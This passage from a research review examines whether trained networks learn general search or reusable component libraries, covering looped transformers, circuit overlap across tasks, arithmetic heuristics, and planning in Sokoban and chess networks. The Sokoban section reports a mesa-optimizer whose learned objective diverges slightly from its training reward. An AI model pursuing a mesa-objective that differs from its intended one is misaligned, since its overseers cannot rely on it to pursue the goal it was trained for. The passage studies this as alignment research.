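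Repeated steps are also harder to learn. *Searching for Search* points out that if a search needs an evaluation function at several stages, training has to learn that function separately for each one. Gradient descent adjusts each copy based only on that copy's contribution, so an improvement in one layer doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

### Facts that a network stores twice

Questions with two steps are a simple test of this reasoning. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" a model has to look up Bob's mother and then look up her boss. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on such questions about fictional people, each of whom had 17 relationships to others. They compared three ways to answer:

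- Store the answer to every two-step question separately.
- Store each fact twice, once in earlier layers for the first lookup and once in later layers for the second.
- Store each fact once and use the same lookup twice.

For 1,000 people, it takes about 10 bits to pick out one person. One copy of the 17,000 relationships takes about 170,000 bits, and two copies take 340,000. Storing every two-step answer takes about 2.9 million bits. (The experiment also included names and other details, which this count leaves out.)

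Earlier research had found that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Johnston and colleagues used this figure to judge which method their models followed. The results best fitted models storing two copies of each fact when they answered directly, but suggested one copy when they first wrote down the answer to the first step.

The models' mistakes also suggested two copies. A model that answered directly could use a fact in the second step only if it had seen that fact used as a second step in training. This evidence is indirect, because attempts to read the intermediate answers from the models' internal vectors failed. Some very small models also got stuck storing every two-step answer separately, although combining facts would have worked better. Training therefore doesn't always find a way to reuse components, even when a transformer can express one.

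Larger models still often get two-step problems wrong. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a model the birth years of three people and pairs each with another person born in the same year. It then asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. All the facts are in the prompt, so the model only has to follow a link and then look up a year. In a single pass, transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Smaller ones did no better than guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger models' advantage. Ten rounds of search in a forward pass would be much harder, although a network trained specifically on search problems might do better than one trained on general text.

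### Looped networks

A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers several times before giving its output, so one copy of a routine can serve every step. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this solves the problem with two-step questions, using an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. During training, the models saw every fact by itself, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. The test questions combined these facts with one another.

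An ordinary 4-layer transformer failed completely to combine the unfamiliar facts. With the same 4 layers run twice, the model learned to combine them, and running the layers four times cut the training it needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000. An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation as 4 layers run twice, never succeeded. It could find the intermediate entity but not take the second step, because training had not led it to store those facts in its later layers. The looped model had only one place to store each fact and could use it at either step.

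The looped models first memorized their training questions, then learned to answer new questions built from familiar combinations, and only much later answered questions that required facts they had never combined. In further experiments, repeating the loop more times at run time let models follow longer chains than they had trained on. Too many repetitions made their answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call "overthinking".

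These results confirm that sharing weights across steps can produce a more general solution. But each lookup follows the relationship named in the question, without comparing alternatives, so the model learned something closer to a fixed library with a loop than to search.

Looping also has a price, which Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured in 116 training runs. Their models all performed about 20 layers' worth of computation per token, but some did so with fewer distinct layers, run up to eight times. They fitted the results with an effective number of parameters,

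N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec counts those inside the loop, and r is the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one. If φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. They found φ = 0.46, so four repetitions were worth about 1.9 distinct copies.

A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but it took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Looping is therefore useful when parameters are scarce but not when computation is. This supports Vendrov's view that a fixed computing budget favors something other than the shortest policy. At least for predicting ordinary text, a network gains more from using different weights at each step than from reusing the same ones.

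The exponent depends on how the looped model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the loop a richer way to carry information from one repetition to the next. It fell to 0.38 when they saved computation by giving only the last repetitions a direct training signal. They saw no consistent difference on math word problems, so it is still unclear how much looping helps with reasoning. Kohli and colleagues cite earlier research in which looped models remembered less than ordinary models of equal depth but tended more toward reasoning.

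Schwethelm and colleagues report that two looped language models, Huginn and Ouro, reached about 3 billion parameters and often matched much larger ordinary models, though each repetition added to the computation needed for training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which presents Ouro, describes looping both as a way to compress a model and as a way for it to reason without writing out the steps. It notes that more repetitions have improved performance on complex reasoning.

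### Written reasoning

An ordinary transformer can get much the same benefit by writing out its reasoning. Each token takes its own forward pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens runs the same weights about 1,000 times, and each run can build on results written earlier. The weights then need only one copy of the 1,000-bit routine, even if a task uses it hundreds of times, provided the model can express the intermediate results in words or symbols. Johnston and colleagues' models did this when they wrote the name of Bob's mother before looking up her boss.

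Musat notes that a transformer with enough room to write can in principle carry out any computation, and expects the weight-norm theorem to hold for most networks that repeat their weights. The 50-step limit in Vendrov's estimate also no longer applies to the whole answer, since a model can write for longer when a problem is harder. Each step still takes time and costs money, so a model that recognizes the answer at once keeps an advantage over one that has to search for it.

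As a result, the compression argument is considerably stronger for a model's written reasoning than for a single forward pass. It still supports only the weaker conclusion that a repeated procedure can be stored compactly. That procedure might be a search or a rule for carrying out the next step of a familiar method, such as long division.

### Constraint relaxation and recursion

Wentworth answered Vendrov with two further reasons to expect search. The first is that search can be both efficient and general. Trying candidates blindly is inefficient, but heuristics can rule out most of them. Although heuristics are usually specialized, Wentworth argues that there are general ways to generate them. The best understood is constraint relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses its solution as a guide to the original one.

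In the sliding puzzle with 15 numbered tiles in a 4-by-4 frame, a tile can move only into the one empty space. Without that rule, each tile could go straight to its place, and the number of moves would be the sum of the tiles' distances. If one tile is three squares from its place, another is two squares away and the rest are in position, the real puzzle takes at least five moves. Dropping a rule can never make the shortest solution longer, so this kind of estimate is never too high, which is the condition under which A* finds a shortest path. The straight-line distance in the road example also comes from dropping a rule.

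Wentworth adds that such heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. The rule for the sliding puzzle works for any target arrangement, and straight-line distance works for any destination. A policy can therefore reuse the same heuristics for many goals, so each new goal adds less to its length.

This is a good reply to the claim that search must be inefficient, but it does less to distinguish search from a library. A heuristic that serves many goals is a shared component, and a specialist can follow it without comparing alternatives. For example, a policy that always heads toward its destination uses straight-line distance and never searches. The stronger part of the argument concerns the generator, which works out heuristics for unfamiliar problems. The generator is a general procedure, and it also needs extra steps because the network must solve the easier problem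 before using the answer.

The second reason is recursion, in which a search calls itself on smaller problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and the same path-finder can plan both halves. If it divides each half again, it handles one problem at the top level, two at the next and four at the one below. A program needs only one copy of the path-finder for all seven. A single forward pass needs at least one copy per level, so three here, even if it can work on all the problems at a given level in parallel. Recursion therefore saves the most when a system can run the same weights again, and almost nothing otherwise.

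Vendrov accepted much of this. He called general generators of heuristics a strong argument against his own post and for learned optimizers that resemble A*, which he now found substantially more likely despite the computation they require. He thought recursion created an even stronger bias toward search, but only in recurrent architectures, which excluded the transformers then in use. He still considered the original compression argument wrong for the machine learning of the time.

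His exception for transformers was reasonable in 2022, when a language model usually gave its answer straight away. It applies much less to a model that first writes pages of reasoning, because such a model can state a subproblem, solve it and return to the main problem, using the same weights for each step.

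## What do language models share across tasks?

The length calculations for a library assume that a network can keep one copy of a component and use it in many tasks. Researchers have found many such components inside language models. How much sharing they find depends heavily on the size of the components they compare. A planner that every task relied on would also show up as a shared component.

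### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

In an early comparison, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) gave two seemingly unrelated tasks to GPT-2 Medium, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's 2019 model. In indirect object identification, the model gets a prompt such as "Anna and Paul went to the shop. Paul gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the color of one of them.

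To find the attention heads responsible, they ran the model on pairs of prompts with different answers, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backward to the heads that feed into those. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. The heads had several roles:

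- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that a word has appeared before. In the first task this is the repeated name, and in the second it is the object that the question asks about.
- Mover heads act last. They attend to the possible answers and raise the score of whichever one gets the most attention.
- Inhibition heads, in the name task, steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, which leaves the other name as the answer.
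- A negative mover head, also in the name task, lowers the score of the repeated name directly.
- Content-gatherer heads, in the color task, bring information about the object in question to the end of the prompt and steer the mover heads toward its color.

In both tasks, the model therefore detects a repetition and then copies a word from the prompt. The repetition marks the word to avoid in the name task and helps locate the word to copy in the color task. The seven heads that the tasks did not share were the three inhibition heads, the negative mover head and three content-gatherer heads.

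GPT-2 Medium always answered the color question with one of the three listed colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colors, which raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colors after the intervention, as expected from the name task.

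The researchers needed the right answer to decide where the four heads should attend, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that GPT-2 Medium was close to solving the task. But the experiment shows that the inhibition heads affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a count of common heads. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about the object reaches the inhibition heads too late for them to use it, and that a recurrent model might use these heads on a second pass. The same limit makes loops inefficient in an ordinary transformer.

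They also point out that such overlap does not always occur. In GPT-2 Small, the name circuit shares essentially no heads with the known circuit for a date task, where the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. But their count covers only attention heads, not MLP blocks.

### Six tasks in newer models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted both across six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about a color in the prompt, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

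Patching each part of a model separately takes a long time, so the experiment used two methods that estimate the importance of all parts at once. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses the gradient of the answer's score. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal that works backward from the output, dividing credit for the answer among the parts of each layer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% by importance in at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

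They then asked whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits of other tasks. For a task A, they calculated

specificity gap = (drop in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A after ablating another task's circuit).

A gap near zero means that A's own circuit matters about as much to A as any other task's circuit does. Consistency is the share of an example's most important parts that belong to the task's circuit. The table gives the median consistency and the average gap in percentage points.

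| Parts compared | Consistency (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were stable from one example to the next, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random parts of the same kinds. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, because the circuits consisted largely of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task.

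Li and Subramani conclude that tasks with shared components don't necessarily share an algorithm, since even addition and science questions use many of the same components. Earlier researchers had often taken shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. MLP blocks may do work that any task needs, such as storing knowledge or putting tokens into a useful form, so disabling them could impair two tasks that the model solves by different procedures.

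They also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one of the two used. Removing the shared components usually did the most damage. Removing those exclusive to one task generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of its accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 25%. So at least one task had important components of its own, even at this coarse level.

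Li and Subramani also offer a more positive reading, that models may develop reusable parts because such parts help them handle new situations. If so, the common core deserves study in its own right. This is close to what the compression argument would predict of a library, but the overlap does not show what the 14 MLP blocks do.

### How the size of the parts matters

An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any neurons. When Li and Subramani compared neurons, the overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions.

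If two tasks use different neurons in an MLP block, they use different weights, so sharing the block does not reduce description length. Overlap between whole MLP blocks may therefore greatly overstate how much of their description two tasks share. The problem is smaller for attention heads because each head is a much smaller part of the network, though a single head can also do more than one job.

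Neuron-level circuits have the opposite weakness of leaving too much out. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, so tasks might share many of the others without the comparison detecting it. Removing a task's neuron-level circuit still usually did considerable damage to performance on that task. The exception was indirect object identification, whose accuracy did not change.

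A third option is to compare features, which are patterns of activity that can involve many neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron may contribute to several unrelated features. Li and Subramani found that feature-level circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as task-specific as neuron-level ones, and only slightly more consistent.

The measured overlap also depends heavily on the method used to find the circuits. Overlap is commonly measured with the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task had an index of 0.23. If every circuit had 50 parts, the first pair would share about 36 and the second about 19. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing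 the task did. A figure such as the 78% in GPT-2 Medium is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts the researchers counted and how they ranked them.

### Heads shared across relations

Another way to look for shared parts is to vary one task slightly. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied an unwanted form of copying in which a model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China after reading that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. Earlier researchers had traced this error to attention heads that they believed were largely specific to each relation.

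Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, including countries and capitals, objects and their colors, and animals and the groups they belong to. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They also ran a joint search over all the relations, and 75 of the 80 heads it found had appeared in at least one of the single-relation searches.

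Chance could account for much of that figure, because 19 random selections of 80 heads from the model's 1,024 would together include about 63 of the joint set's heads. The average overlap is stronger evidence, since a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the joint set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. On average, removing the joint set also undid the copying slightly more effectively than removing the relation's own set, and it did less harm to the model's ordinary answers.

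Heads found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones and least well on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe a shared core with smaller additions for particular relations. This resembles a fixed library, but they note that removing heads does not fully identify the algorithm that determines whether the model gives the right answer or the copied one.

A stricter test is to choose the heads on one task and keep them fixed on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in Pythia-410M that responded to the numbers of Bs and Cs in artificial sequences. They gave the model sixteen short reports in English and asked whether more of them supported one state than another, such as an item being open or closed. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points,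 compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. But heads selected for one ordering of the symbols sometimes failed to reproduce the effect for another ordering, even though the two tasks look almost identical.

### Heads that carry the name of the task

A user can ask for a capital by describing the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or by giving examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models use the same attention heads for both kinds of prompt. They identified the words that each head's output most favors. For some heads, these words described the task instead of answering it, with forms of "city" for capitals and words like "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms.

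Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. By contrast, the function-vector heads that matter for few-shot learning mostly differ between the two prompting styles. The 73% measures overlap between two ways of posing the same task, so it is weak evidence about sharing between different tasks. The model often used different lexical task heads for unrelated tasks, but many of the same ones for similar tasks.

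The output of a shared head could still vary by task. One head favored "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name the maker of a product. A count of common parts would miss this difference and treat the head as fully shared.

To test whether these heads' outputs affect the answer, Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs over many prompts and inserted the average into a prompt that states no task, such as "Japan:". The heads accounted for about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs recorded from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help the model name capitals.

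The lexical task heads appear to work by influencing retrieval heads, which extract facts about the subject. A retrieval head might bring up "Tokyo", "Japanese" or "kimonos" in response to Japan, and the task signal favors the fact that fits the task. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the signal, more retrieval heads favored the correct answer. In a separate experiment on programming problems, strengthening the heads associated with Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python in 90% of its completions.

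Ambiguous examples can lead a model to perform the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should have named the car's maker, Dodge, but it answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 and the country it comes from. Prompts with this kind of ambiguity activated the attention heads for the country task more strongly and those for the maker task less strongly.

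### Arithmetic as a collection of narrow rules

Language models' arithmetic can be compared with a short general procedure taught in school: work through the digits from right to left and carry where necessary. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models with up to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic quite differently. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single token, without writing any working.

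In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for most of the model's performance on one arithmetic operation. For 91% of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues identified a simple rule that roughly describes when the neuron is active. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number has a certain remainder or pattern of digits.

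The model gets an answer by adding up many such effects. Suppose one rule favors numbers from 150 to 180, another favors numbers ending in 8, and a third favors numbers from 140 to 160. (The last two are invented for this example.) The only number all three favor is 158, the correct answer, although none of the rules performs subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

Researchers tested the explanation by predicting, from the numbers in a prompt, which rules should apply to it, and then disabling the neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. Disabling one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by only 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, partly because the other rules still supported the right answer. The prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable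 rules on average than those it got right, but the rules' combined effect on the correct answer was slightly weaker.

About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other operation. The rules also developed gradually. Pythia-6.9B's developers released copies of the model from many stages of training, and the rules already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that did it well. There was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, or that a general algorithm took over later.

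This result would be surprising if training selected the shortest program, because column addition takes far less code than a long list of rules about ranges and remainders. But the list may suit a forward pass better, because many rules can act at the same time, while carrying has to proceed in order. These models also read each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama-3-8B) as a single token, so the input doesn't separate the digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

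The evidence from arithmetic does not rule out networks learning compact procedures. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network's internal complexity typically falls during this change. They argue that compact circuits and shallow heuristics exist side by side in the same language model, so evidence from one task may not carry over to another.

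### The same rules in other formats

A narrow rule can still be useful in many contexts. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of a set of multiplication problems when they were written as Python code, 75% in ordinary symbols and 65% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the model used different neurons for each format. They found a compact set of neurons that mattered in all three. When the model solved a problem in another format but failed in symbols, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, whereas copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

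The result shows that the formats share neurons, but it may overstate how much of the calculation they share. The copied activity came from a run that had solved the same problem, and the answer is already present in the network by those layers, so copying may have supplied the answer directly instead of repairing the calculation. Naganna and colleagues also classified the neurons by the kind of rule they follow. Only 31% fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, although the categories overlapped considerably.

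Models also seem to use cues when comparing measurements, even though a short procedure would work for every pair of units of the same kind. One can convert both quantities to the same unit and compare the numbers. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. Errors clustered in cases where the larger number and the larger unit favor different answers, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m.

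Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths. A formula that used only two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, compared with 69% for the true difference on a logarithmic scale. For close comparisons, the figures were 76% and 2%. Part of this larger gap is unavoidable, since the true difference barely varies among close comparisons. But they also shifted the model's answers by changing its internal representations of the two cues, which supports the view that the model uses them.

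Language models can reuse components well beyond problems that look like arithmetic. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

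The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a list of references, it helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18.

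This is a clear example of a shared component because the feature does one fixed lookup and the model uses the result in very different contexts. It is less clear how the model detects that a journal reference calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. The Anthropic researchers left these questions, which concern the composition rule, for future work.

### Why overlap cannot identify a general procedure

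Shared components are evidence against a network made of specialists that share nothing. They don't distinguish a fixed library from a single general procedure, because both would have overlapping circuits. If every task called the same planner, the planner would belong to every task's circuit, and removing it would damage every task. The 14 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B fit this pattern, but so would blocks that store facts and prepare inputs for separate routines.

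The signal from the lexical task heads comes closest to a task that the model receives as input. It describes the task, and changing it changes what the retrieval heads contribute. But Yang and colleagues mostly used tasks whose answers the model had already learned, such as naming capitals and antonyms. As with function vectors, the signal could just select one of many stored routines. None of these studies changed only the goal, to one for which the network had no stored routine, and checked whether the same components worked out how to reach it.

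## Have trained networks learned one search procedure that serves many goals?

Some trained networks plan. The clearest case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It uses one learned procedure to find routes to any arrangement of targets, but its goals are all of the same kind. Networks that play chess or write rhymes also look ahead, though the evidence that they use a single planner is weaker. Nobody has shown any of these procedures working in a second, unrelated domain.

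### Sokoban

A Sokoban player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two research groups studied networks of a design called DRC, which has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It also applies the same weights at every square of the grid, so it can store a repeated procedure with few weights. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. They had no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game.

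Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal state at each square. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto the square and from which direction, and another predicted which way a box would leave it. Early in a level, these predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route ran into an obstacle. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

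To test whether these internal routes caused the behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the internal state to mark the short route as unused and point toward the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

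Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a similar network. Its state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

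1. Filters that detect boxes and targets start short path segments next to them.
2. Small sets of weights, called plan-extension kernels, lengthen the segments one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. They favor going straight over turning.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the segment, which erases a dead end and lets another route grow.
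4. Where two segments lead in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the backtracking step by turning the negative numbers at obstacles positive. In the channels that hold long-term plans, this stopped the network from erasing the neighboring part of the route in 85.1% of cases. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

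This is search even in Vendrov's narrower sense, because the network grows alternative routes and discards some of them. The kernels are components that the network reuses all over the board. They also encode where each move leads, so they serve as part of a model of the game. The searched library in the worked example had a short description only if its components could also serve as a model in this way.

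Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs slightly from the one it was trained on. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so shorter solutions earned more. But the path channels don't record length, and short routes usually win because they connect first. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the stronger one, which was 13 squares long, over one of 7 squares. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

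The difference is harmless, but it is a measured gap between a mesa-objective and a base objective. It is more debatable whether the network "explicitly represents" its objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each action is, but the preference for short routes is only implicit in how fast the plans grow.

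Target locations are part of the input, so a network can use the same weights to plan for any arrangement of targets, much as A* can search for a path to any destination. Bush and colleagues' network also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Taufeeque and colleagues' network trained on 10-by-10 boards but could solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15. Its plans weakened over longer distances, and multiplying some of its recurrent weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25, an improvement that a stored collection of routes would not show.

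Still, the only kind of goal in Sokoban is to get a box onto a target. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network with a different design. Because these networks were trained separately, they show that training can produce a planner more than once, but they don't show that one planner can serve two games.

### Chess

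Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a hand-coded tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. Even so, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

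That rating doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. A player who knows many tactical patterns might recognize a good sacrifice without working out what follows. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move.

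They tested this by replacing the network's internal values on one square with values from a slightly altered position. In a middle layer, doing this to the third move's destination lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. The largest effect from an unrelated square was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also read the third move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

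The network has dozens of other heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They seem to help the network compute which moves a piece could make from a square it has not yet reached. Like the kernels in the Sokoban network, these heads are shared components that also model part of the game.

Jenner and colleagues studied the best line of play, and their evidence did not show whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line, counting both players' turns, often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it compares where the two moves lead. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint.

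The evidence that this is one procedure is mixed. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified responds to similar patterns of moves early and late in a line, so the network reuses some components at different depths. But that head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and a different head matters more in other lines. In other kinds of position, different heads matter, or no single head stands out. This looks more like a set of related look-ahead routines than a single planner, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

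*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) used another version of Leela to compare the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. The network therefore seems to assess moves in parallel, using mostly different features. It could still be using the same procedure for each move, because many features are tied to particular squares, and the same kind of assessment could use different features in different parts of the board.

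One of their examples does count against a thorough search. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Removing a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised that probability to 91.7%. A procedure that checked the result of every move would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

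Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this kind of failure is common. They converted the network's intermediate layers into move choices and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The last layers favored safer moves, and in most of these puzzles the right move was a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal state away from one of these safety preferences, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

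Leela's network is trained to imitate the results of a tree search, and on these puzzles that search put an average of 93.1% of its effort into the right move, so the training objective doesn't explain the network's mistakes. The network had apparently learned a preference for safety that is useful in ordinary games but misleading in these positions. Look-ahead influences its moves, but other heuristics can outweigh it. So even if part of a network searches for ways to achieve some objective, the network as a whole may not pursue that objective.

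All these experiments used the ordinary rules of chess, under which the goal is always to win. Cruz suggests testing modified rules. A harder test would be to keep the parts that look ahead fixed and make the network play to lose, as in the variant where players compete to give their pieces away.

### Planning a word in advance

Researchers can change a goal more directly in language models, because they can sometimes find the internal features for a word the model has not yet written. The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in the same 2025 research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes their experiment and tests whether the result holds in smaller models.

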